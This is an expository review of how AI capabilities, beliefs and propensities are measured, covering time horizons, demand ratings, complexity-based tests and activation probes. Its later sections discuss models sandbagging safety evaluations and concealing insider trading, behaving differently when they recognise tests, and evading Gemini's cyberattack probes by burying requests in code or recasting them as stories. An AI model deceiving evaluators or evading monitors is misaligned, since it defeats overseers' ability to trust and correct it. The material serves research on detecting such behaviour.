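Using a time horizon to measure ability assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. This holds fairly well on METR's tasks. A straight line relating average success to the logarithm of human time had an R² of about 0.8. But tasks of equal length can still differ in difficulty, so Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. After accounting for length, each extra point went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. These tasks averaged 3.2 points, whereas the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between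 9 and 15. A horizon measured on METR's tasks therefore probably overstates the length of messy tasks that a model can complete.

The formula also treats every doubling of human time as the same step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting difficulty follow any rising curve. Their fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures, mainly because it improved the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

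One possible reason for the flat stretch is overhead, which makes an easy task longer without making it harder for a model. In METR's recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996) more closely than the researchers' own corrected horizons did. So METR's figures may be a good measure of ability even where they are inaccurate as times.

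How long a task takes a person also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real problems from METR's software to the people who maintain it and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers', so a two-hour horizon means two hours for a skilled newcomer. A maintainer might finish the same task in 15 minutes.

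Inaccurate task times can also distort the trend. For SWE-bench Verified, the only available times were annotators' estimates, which put the easiest group of problems at about 4 minutes. When METR had contractors try four of these problems, the contractors took 33 minutes on average. Weak models mostly solve easy problems, so underestimating the times for easy problems shortens weak models' horizons and makes later progress look faster. On this benchmark, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

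Counting only successful attempts biases the estimates in the other direction. People failed more than half the time on many of the longest tasks, and those who succeeded were probably the faster ones. If so, the recorded lengths are too short, and so are the horizons of strong models. But including the failures is not simple, because METR's pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on. When the researchers applied their method to the human attempts, they got a human horizon of only 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to 8 hours per task.

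### Rating the demands of each question

The time a task takes people is a single number, so even when measured perfectly it can't explain why a model passes a ten-minute history question and fails a ten-minute chemistry question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each question on 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five are branches of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and its "volume", the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

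Volume is close to METR's measure of difficulty. Keeping it separate helps because ten simple additions take longer than one and offer more chances to slip, but require no more skill at arithmetic. The researchers also record how hard each question's answer is to guess. A question with four options gets 75%, since a random guess is wrong three times in four.

For each demand, they wrote a rubric with levels from 0 to 5+ and three example questions per level. The language model GPT-4o then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, a collection they call ADeLe. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on levels, which correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 on average. People and GPT-4o evidently understand the rubrics in much the same way, but whether the levels match what is difficult for models can only be judged from the models' results.

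Each model gets a separate ability score for each demand. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, the researchers keep the questions on which no other demand has a higher level, group them by level, and fit a falling curve to the success rates, like METR's. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of these questions correctly and scored 4.3. If someone repeated each level-5 question 500 times in the test, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

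Among the 15 models in the study, ability on the knowledge demands depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step did better on logical and quantitative reasoning and on identifying relevant information. A single factor that tracks model size, of the kind Kearns criticised, would hide this difference.

Researchers can also use the ratings to check what a benchmark tests. One civil service examination is designed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on several other abilities. A model could fail them because it lacks knowledge and be mistaken for a poor reasoner.

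The simplest way to use a profile is to compare it with a new question's demands and expect failure if any demand is well above the matching ability. Zhou and colleagues tested a stronger method of prediction. For each of the 15 models, they trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict success from a question's demand levels and its guessability. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the question's words, and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the question text.

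| Basis of the prediction | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, but they took far less computation. Once the questions had ratings, training took 4 seconds per tested model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The ratings did better than both alternatives on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers withheld whole benchmarks, the ratings still scored 0.75, while the alternatives dropped sharply. Using a model's average accuracy would score 0.5, because it assigns the same chance to every question.

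An AUROC of 0.75 is high enough to help decide which questions to send to which model, but predictions about single answers will still often be wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop in accuracy on new benchmarks to gaps in their data, since their 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands. They expect broader coverage to make predictions as accurate on new benchmarks as on familiar ones, but they have not yet shown this.

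Estimates at the top of the scale are even less reliable. The best models still answered many level-5 questions correctly, so the data don't show where their success rate would fall to half. To complete the curves, the researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. Any ability estimate above 5 therefore depends heavily on that choice. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that this first version, from March 2025, predates much more powerful models.

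### Difficulty from the shortest rule

Nobody can time people on a task that no person can finish, and it is hard to write a rubric for abilities that nobody has seen. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to get round both problems with algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He uses a variant due to Leonid Levin that adds the program's running time:

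Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)

Levin's formula takes the minimum of ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) over all programs p that produce x, where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and τ(p) is the number of steps it takes. Suppose the best program is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps. The formula gives 20 + 10 = 30 bits. There are about a million programs of that length, so running each for 1,024 steps takes about a billion steps, or 2³⁰. Each additional bit doubles the work of finding the program by systematic search, so the number of bits can serve as a measure of difficulty.

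In the test, models continue sequences. One begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", and its rule is to list Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. Hernández-Orallo and a colleague built the original C-test in 1998 on a very simple computer language, in which such a rule would be enormously long. The new version uses a small language model as the reference machine, with the rules written in English. A rule's length is measured by how improbable its words are under that model. A word with a probability of one in eight adds 3 bits.

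The reference model is given the start of the sequence before it assigns the rule a number of bits, so hints that the sequence already suggests take few bits. If the smallest hint found that lets the model continue correctly takes 40 bits, and the model uses 4,096 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), the difficulty is 40 + log₂(4,096) = 40 + 12 = 52 bits. The true minimum could be lower, since nobody can try every possible hint.

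Each item is a sequence built from a rule, so its answer is fixed before anyone attempts it. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the rules and looked for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. For instance, "a, b, b, c, c" could be the nth letter repeated n times, which makes the next term c, or one a followed by each later letter twice, which makes it d. The procedure reveals more terms until no rival of similar complexity remains. In the final check, the reference model Qwen3-14B has to continue the sequence when given a hint. Of 151 items, 51 passed every stage.

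Twelve models then took the test, including several far stronger than Qwen3-14B. Difficulty in bits correlated with their success at −0.79. Each model's ability was again estimated as the difficulty at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and these estimates correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index for the ten models that the index also covers. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, the fitted chance of success falls below a third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380 bits. A weak model can therefore help to build and grade questions that a much stronger one will probably fail.

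The evidence for Levin's formula in particular is weaker. The size of the hint, without the running time, correlated with success at −0.78. Even the improbability of the visible terms, which involves no search for a rule, correlated at −0.68. With 51 items, these results can't show that including running time improves the prediction.

The number of bits also depends on the reference model. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of success falls to a third at 190 bits. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, it falls to a third at 283 bits, which is above the difficulty of the hardest item Qwen3-8B could certify. Hernández-Orallo describes bits as a ratio scale, on which 200 is twice 100, but evaluators can compare two results only if both were measured with the same reference model.

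### Comparing the sources of difficulty

| Source of difficulty | What a new task requires | Can it grade a task that no model solves? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers | Attempts by many models | No | Values shift with the set of models |
| Human time | Skilled people who can finish it | Yes, if people can | Depends on who does the timed work |
| Rated demands | A language model and a rubric | Yes, up to the rubric's top level | The rubric may omit what models find hard |
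| Shortest rule | An author who starts from the answer | Yes | Depends on the reference model; so far covers only sequences |

Human time is very useful for forecasts about software work because everyone understands an hour, but it is the most expensive source of difficulty estimates and doesn't suit every field. Nguyen and Fithian note that it predicted success poorly when METR repeated its analysis on tasks about understanding videos. A company deciding whether to give a particular legal question to a model would learn more from demand ratings, which cost little to produce and can indicate which ability the model lacks. The C-test is for models for which other tests are too easy, but a model's skill at continuing sequences may be a poor predictor of its skill at designing pumps.

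Evaluators can check any of these measures by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' answers, as in item response theory, and plotting that estimate against the value they fixed beforehand. Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch in human time this way, and they recommend the same plot for other measures. The check makes the method less independent of the models, but evaluators needn't change the fixed values for each new model.

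The method works only where some models succeed and others fail. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the nearly straight line may not continue for tasks longer than today's, because another tenfold increase in human time could make tasks only slightly harder for models or very much harder. The same uncertainty applies to the C-test's hardest items. A value of 380 bits is a prediction about models that don't exist yet, and evaluators can test it only when some of those models begin to solve the item.

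## Can answers reveal what a model believes or tends to do?

Beliefs and propensities are harder to estimate than abilities. Two AI models with the same belief may act differently because they weigh the downsides differently, and a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Researchers have recently built statistical models for both, which they judge by how well some of an AI model's answers can be used to predict its other answers.

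### The interpretationist view of belief

On the interpretationist view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent who has them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the view to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett wrote in 1981 that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as such an agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

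Some philosophers think this is too generous. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it leads us to attribute mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of "quasi-beliefs" instead. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that a quasi-belief is defined the same way as an interpretationist's belief, but Chalmers doesn't offer the definition as a theory of what belief is. Quasi-beliefs are enough for an evaluator who wants to predict behaviour. They are close to what MacCorquodale and Meehl called intervening variables, which only summarise observations.

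In practice, it is also hard to infer beliefs from behavior without knowing the goals behind it. If a hungry animal digs under a tree, we can infer that it expects to find food there because we know it wants food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are much less sure what goals, if any, to attribute to a language model, which also makes deception hard to label.

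Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, show how to test a stated belief without knowing the model's goals. They assume only that the model acts roughly as if it were trying to get good results on average. If the model acts on the probability it states, two conditions must hold. First, its decisions must not reflect any information about the true answer that the stated probability leaves out. A model fails this condition if it repeatedly gives two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only the one who turns out to have it. Second, as the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

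The researchers tested four models on four diagnostic tasks, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision gave some information about the true diagnosis that the stated probability did not. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The second condition clearly held in nine combinations and clearly failed in one. In the other six, the data were consistent with a weaker version of it.

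### One number for sixteen answers

An evaluator can treat a model's stated probability as one of several noisy measurements of its belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) represents that belief as a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. The number is how strongly the model believes a yes-or-no statement, such as that a certain patient has chronic kidney disease.

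They put 16 requests about each patient to the model. Three ask how likely the disease is: as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One of these simply asks whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 specify the stakes in one of three ways:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
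- Assume that missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

An agent that maximises its expected result would say yes to all three whenever it puts the probability above 20%. The researchers used four such thresholds, from 5% to 33%.

Their rule for decisions is

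logit P(a = 1) = α + β logit(z)

Here a = 1 means the model takes the action, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The number α sets how readily the model acts, and β, which must be positive, sets how strongly its choice depends on the belief.

Suppose α = 0, β = 2 and z = 0.7. The odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and their logarithm is 0.85. Multiplying by 2 gives 1.69, or a probability of about 0.84 that the model takes the action. The probability would be 0.5 at z = 0.5 and 0.16 at z = 0.3, so this model acts more often than not when z is above 0.5. Raising α to 2.77 would lower that threshold to 0.2.

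The rule is the rising curve from item response theory, with each patient's z in place of a test-taker's ability and each request in place of a question.

Stated probabilities have a separate rule:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe values between 0 and 1. Here its mean is z, and φ sets how closely the model's reports cluster around z. If z = 0.7 and φ = 20, the reports average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The reporting rule also fixes the scale of z. The decision rule alone would leave that scale open, as item response theory leaves open the scale of ability.

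The test is only meaningful if the rules are simple, because complicated enough rules can reproduce any set of answers from one number. For example, we could write 16 yes-or-no answers as a string of ones and zeros, put a decimal point in front, and have the rule for each request pick out its own digit, but we wouldn't call that number a belief. Testing predictions on held-out answers would catch this, because the missing digits can't be worked out from the others. But it wouldn't rule out a model that reliably screens at z = 0.2, refuses at 0.4 and screens again at 0.6. Requiring each rule to be a curve that can only rise does rule that out, so if z still predicts the answers, it does so in the way we would expect of a belief.

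Yamin and colleagues need a similar restriction, so they let an agent's preferences depend on its action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the patient's other details. Without that limit, an evaluator could justify any behaviour by inventing preferences to fit it.

### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The first was screening for kidney disease, using records from a US national health survey. The second was Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model read the transcript of a game from one player's position and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, it read two versions of a social science experiment and judged which would produce the higher average response.

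They fitted the rules separately for each model and domain, and kept 20% of the cases for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with R² and the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. The most capable models had concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 and an R² of 60 to 90%. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions shifted weakly and noisily with z, whereas the most capable models' decisions came close to switching at a fixed threshold.

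So far, the researchers had fitted a rule for each request in advance. To predict unfamiliar requests, they used a shared rule:

logit P(a = 1) = α + β(logit(z) − logit(τ))

The new term, τ, is the threshold implied by the request. With α = 0, β = 2 and z = 0.3, the model screens the patient with a probability of 0.75 if the threshold is 20%, and 0.42 if it is 33%. The researchers fitted this rule on two of the three ways of stating the stakes and tested it on the third. They did the same with the three domains, then changed both the domain and the way of stating the stakes at once. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. This is better evidence for a shared belief than the first set of results, since a rule that only captured how a model responds to one kind of prompt would probably fail on another. For weaker models, the predictions were significantly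 less accurate.

Two more complex versions did not detectably improve the predictions in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. One gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, in case the answers depended on a second belief or disposition. The other replaced the straight line in the decision rule with a flexible curve. That curve still had to rise, so the comparison doesn't test whether a curve that both rises and falls would predict better.

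An evaluator may not need all 16 requests. For the best models, the numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the other answers combined. For weak models, that one answer was a considerably worse summary.

Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent requests. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take the same action under an equivalent threshold. Their answers may still depend on the same belief, but an evaluator can't assume a model that reports 25% will accept every bet that is favourable at 25%. The strongest model nearly followed the instructed thresholds and responded similarly under both framings.

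### Does the model hold the number?

These results show that belief is a useful summary of how capable models answer this kind of question, but not that a model stores z anywhere. Every request included the details of the case, so a model that worked out each answer from scratch, using a patient's age and blood pressure, could be just as consistent as one that used a stored estimate. An interpretationist would count both as having the belief. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that language models have beliefs.

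It's also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model or to one run of it. The researchers had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning also predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning. To predict a decision, an evaluator should therefore ask for the probability after the reasoning that leads to that decision, where possible.

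A consistent pretence would also pass the test. If a model answered all 16 requests as though a healthy patient were ill, the estimator would return a high z. Yamin and colleagues concede the same about their own conditions, and describe passing them as closer to failing to disprove a reported belief than to proving it. This limitation is serious when the evaluator suspects sandbagging.

The evidence so far covers single decisions about statements that are either true or false. A software agent working for several hours has many beliefs, or something like them, and changes them during the task. Nobody has shown that one number per question would predict the agent's behaviour.

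### Propensities with an ideal range

Suppose a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average, the options are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. An overly cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. As caution increases, the chance of choosing the best option rises and then falls, so a curve that only rises can't describe it.

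Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit, l, and an upper limit, u. A model is likely to succeed if its propensity, θ, lies between them:

P(success) = A / [(1 + exp(−a(θ − l))) × (1 + exp(−a(u − θ)))]

The first bracket makes success more likely as θ passes the lower limit, and the second makes it less likely as θ passes the upper one. The factor A scales the curve to peak at 1 in the middle of the range. The slope, a, is steeper for narrow ranges, which keeps the chance of success near one half at both limits.

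The researchers measure risk aversion, θ, on a scale from −3 (reckless) to +3 (extremely cautious), and set the limits of the $10 question at −3 and 1. With their standard settings, the chance of success is 1.00 at θ = −1, 0.90 at 0, 0.54 at 1 and 0.17 at 2. If a question has no upper limit, the second bracket equals 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary curve for ability.

GPT-4.1 used a written rubric to set the limits for each test question. Starting from a neutral model at 0, it moved outwards in each direction until it judged that a model with that propensity would no longer choose the best option. Every range therefore includes 0, and a strong propensity in either direction never helps a model choose the best option.

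The researchers wrote 1,412 questions about four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They instructed twelve models to show each propensity at seven different levels. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the instructed and measured levels had a correlation of at least 0.9. For introversion, only four of the twelve models reached that correlation.

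Some of this agreement comes from the design. The instruction for strong risk aversion tells the model to take the safe option unless the risky one has more than twice its expected value or the safe one guarantees a significant loss, which nearly dictates the answers. The agreement shows that the estimator can detect a large, deliberate shift, but an evaluator usually wants to know the propensity a model has without such instructions.

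The results for Llama 3.2, a small model, show how difficult that is. With no instructions, it scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is close to reckless. When told to have no preference, it scored 1.33, and when told to take the greatest possible risk, it scored −0.27. A stable trait would not produce this pattern. Some of the model's errors may have nothing to do with risk, and the formula can't allow for that because it gives any model in the middle of the range a 100% chance of success.

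### Do propensities improve prediction?

To test whether propensities help predict a model's success beyond what its ability predicts, the researchers used 360 questions about short texts. Half the questions had no answer in the text, so a model that tends to speak beyond its knowledge (ultracrepidarianism) should do badly on them. The researchers trained a random forest to predict each model's success from the 18 demand ratings developed by Zhou and colleagues, then added the range of ultracrepidarianism that each question tolerates. Average AUROC rose by just under 0.02, from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70.

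The researchers repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams. Adding propensities made no detectable difference when the random forest had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks. Prediction was hardest when they withheld a whole benchmark from training. In that case, adding propensities raised AUROC slightly, by 0.019 on average, and improved prediction for ten of the twelve models.

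Both ends of the range matter. Replacing the range with its midpoint lowered AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.02 on the first set of questions. The midpoint is 0 both for a question on which any level of caution succeeds and for one that requires perfect neutrality, though propensity determines success only on the second.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues overstate these results by presenting them as evidence that propensities measured on one benchmark predict behaviour on others. The random forest used ratings of the questions, but not the propensity scores from the earlier experiment or the two-sided curve. A direct test would measure a model's propensity on one set of questions, then predict its answers to new questions using only that score and the new questions' limits.

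## What can be read from a model's activations?

A model that consistently pretends to lack a capability can pass every check based on its answers, so evaluators also examine its activations. The simplest tool is the linear probe. A newer method is to train another language model to describe the activations in sentences.

### Building a linear probe

A language model splits a text into tokens and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

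score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe counts the property as present.

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They started with pairs of short texts that ask the model whether it is aware of being evaluated and differ only in the answer that follows, "yes" or "no". They recorded the model's activations for each text, averaged the "yes" and "no" groups separately, and used the difference between the averages as the probe's weights.

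Suppose a token had only two activations, which average 3 and 1 in the "yes" texts and 1 and 2 in the "no" texts. The weights are then 2 and −1. The average "yes" text scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the average "no" text scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so the midpoint, 2.5, is a natural threshold. A new text with activations of 2.5 and 1 scores 4, which is above the threshold, so it is classified as "yes". For a text with many tokens, the researchers averaged the tokens' scores.

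Many other probes use logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the scores predict the labels of the training texts as well as possible. Either way, the evaluator must also choose a layer and a threshold, then test the probe on different data. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on six sets of texts at each of the model's 80 layers, 480 probes in all. They compared the probes on separate questions about whether a situation belongs to testing or deployment. The probe they selected, from layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.816, which is probably a little too high because they used the same questions to choose the layer.

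### Controls

A probe with thousands of weights, trained on a few hundred texts, can separate almost any two groups of those texts, even groups formed at random. One control is therefore to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe, and test it on new texts. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores expected by chance, and the probe trained on the original labels has to score above that range.

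Nguyen and colleagues instead used random weights, which are a weaker control because they have not been fitted to anything. The random weights scored 0.517, and prompt length alone scored 0.584. Their most informative comparison was a probe trained on "yes" and "no" answers without the question about evaluation. It scored 0.682, more than halfway from guessing to 0.816, so a good part of the result may come from a general difference between "yes" and "no".

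Another control is a classifier given only the text. If it is as accurate as the probe, the probe may be detecting style. But the probe may still be detecting the property it is meant to detect, since the model, too, can recognise a test only from the text. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator needs texts in which style doesn't predict the property.

Devbunova (2026) created such texts for *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* She first trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B as usual, using benchmark questions as examples of evaluation and real users' requests as examples of deployment. She then had another model rewrite users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. She trained a second probe on all four kinds of text in the table, so that format no longer indicated the label.

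| Texts | Usual probe: share classed as evaluation | Second probe: share classed as evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Users' requests | 0% | 0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as test questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the layout of a test question. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone while keeping their layout had almost no effect on the probe's output.

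Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept. Her evidence for this is weaker, because the held-out texts came from the same four collections as the training texts. A probe could score just as well by recognising each collection, for instance from the style of the model that did the rewriting. Testing it on a fifth collection, from another domain, would be a better check. Neither probe classed any prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. By contrast, a probe of the same name by Nguyen and colleagues, on a larger model, classed 94% of prompts from a sandbagging test and all of those from an insider-trading test as evaluation.

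### A readable property may go unused

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property. The model's later layers may not use that information. For example, after a model reads a letter, a probe might detect whether the spelling is British or American, but the model's answer to an arithmetic problem in the letter wouldn't depend on the spelling.

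A model's activations can carry a distinction that its answers don't reflect. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a question described testing or deployment, then reworded the questions. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on its activations for the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the reworded questions. To find out whether a model uses a direction in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and observe how its behaviour changes.

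### Probes for deception

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a probe intended to detect a model's intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The training texts are simple statements of fact. Each appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one, so its wording can't reveal which instruction came before it. The researchers also leave out the last five tokens, where the statement turns out to be true or false. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best distinguish the two instructions.

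Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it achieved AUROCs above 0.96, which is a strong result for a probe trained on statements about topics such as whales. But it sometimes flagged completely honest answers as deceptive, and Parrack and colleagues later found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

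Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The average AUROC was 0.689, but it was only 0.374 on a set in which models are pressured to lie about facts. On that set, the probe did worse than guessing, giving the honest answer the higher deception score in about 63% of pairs.

The researchers then trained 2,000 probes to see which choices mattered. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice among three layers for 2.7%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the worst set from 0.374 to 0.697. With the best of these instructions for each set, the average rose to 0.797. But the researchers picked those instructions after seeing the results, so an evaluator who has to choose in advance should expect a lower score. The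 best single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721.

When a separate probe was trained on each of the ten sets, nine of the probes scored at least 0.993 on their own set. The activations within each set therefore differed in some readable way, but the weights that separated one set did not carry over to the others. Some of the separation may come from quirks of the sets rather than from deception.

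Changes of style can also break a deception probe. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, which collapsed when the style changed. Training on varied styles brought the average back to about 0.98, even on styles not in the training data. Kumar attributes the fragility to narrow training data, and this result supports that explanation for style. The probes also failed to transfer between domains, so training on varied styles doesn't solve the problem of different kinds of deception. An evaluator worried about sandbagging should therefore train and test a probe on sandbagging rather than rely on its score for lies in general.

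### Probes in deployed systems

Companies already use probes for a more modest purpose, detecting dangerous requests. Whether a request is dangerous depends on the user's text, so experts can label examples without knowing what the model believes. Probes also add very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts. When the researchers hid attacks among large amounts of computer code, the probe missed 99.13%.

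Averaging causes this failure. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a 200-token prompt but −0.94 in a 10,000-token prompt, where the harmless tokens outweigh the attack. Using the highest running average instead reduced the share of long attacks missed to 1.73%, but that probe wrongly flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The researchers chose a more complex probe, no longer strictly linear, that takes the highest score over windows of ten tokens. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 11.48% of those conversations.

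The threshold reflects how much harm each kind of error does. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and users would notice constant refusals. They also combined the probe with a language model that is used only on the uncertain cases. The combination cost roughly a fiftieth as much to run as the language model alone and made slightly fewer errors, although the margins of error were wide.

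These results informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but those probes are still easy to evade. When another model disguised the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when asked to classify the same prompts.

Probes can also help a system that already has good text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares the two on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so one is more likely to catch what the other misses.

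### Do measures of evaluation awareness agree?

Evaluators can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, count how often it mentions testing unprompted, probe its activations, or see whether its behaviour changes when a prompt looks more like a test. If these methods all measure the same property, a model that scores high on one should usually score high on the others.

Nayan and colleagues compared six such measures across 37 open models. When asked to classify transcripts, 24 of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's texts, in which format does not reliably indicate purpose, no model exceeded 0.622. A model's skill at classifying transcripts barely correlated with its result on those texts (−0.18) or with the strength of the signal a probe found in its activations (−0.11).

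Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their behaviour less when the researchers reframed harmful requests, for example as hypothetical (−0.79). The relationship was almost as strong after accounting for model size. We would expect the opposite if recognising a test made a model adjust its behaviour more.

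The 14 other results are weaker evidence that the measures are independent than they look. With about 35 models, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.33 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed modest relationships. The smallest models also scored close to chance on the transcripts, which adds noise to any comparison. Still, if the measures were interchangeable, the correlations would be far higher.

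*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares what a probe detects with what the model states on the same prompts. The probes, for six models, were built from 16 pairs of texts. In each pair, one text tells the model it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, every probe separated users' conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Those two sources also differ in format, so Devbunova's objection applies here too.

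The researchers then had GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each answer to the benchmark expressed awareness of being tested, from 0 to 3. For every model, at least 93.9% of answers scored 0. The correlation between the rating and the probe's score never exceeded 0.19 at any layer, and for four of the six models random weights did at least as well. However, this comparison had little chance of finding agreement, because all the prompts came from a test and very few answers mentioned it.

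Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models with the probe's direction. This raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. A direction can therefore influence what a model writes about being tested even when the activations' natural variation along it doesn't predict which answers will mention a test.

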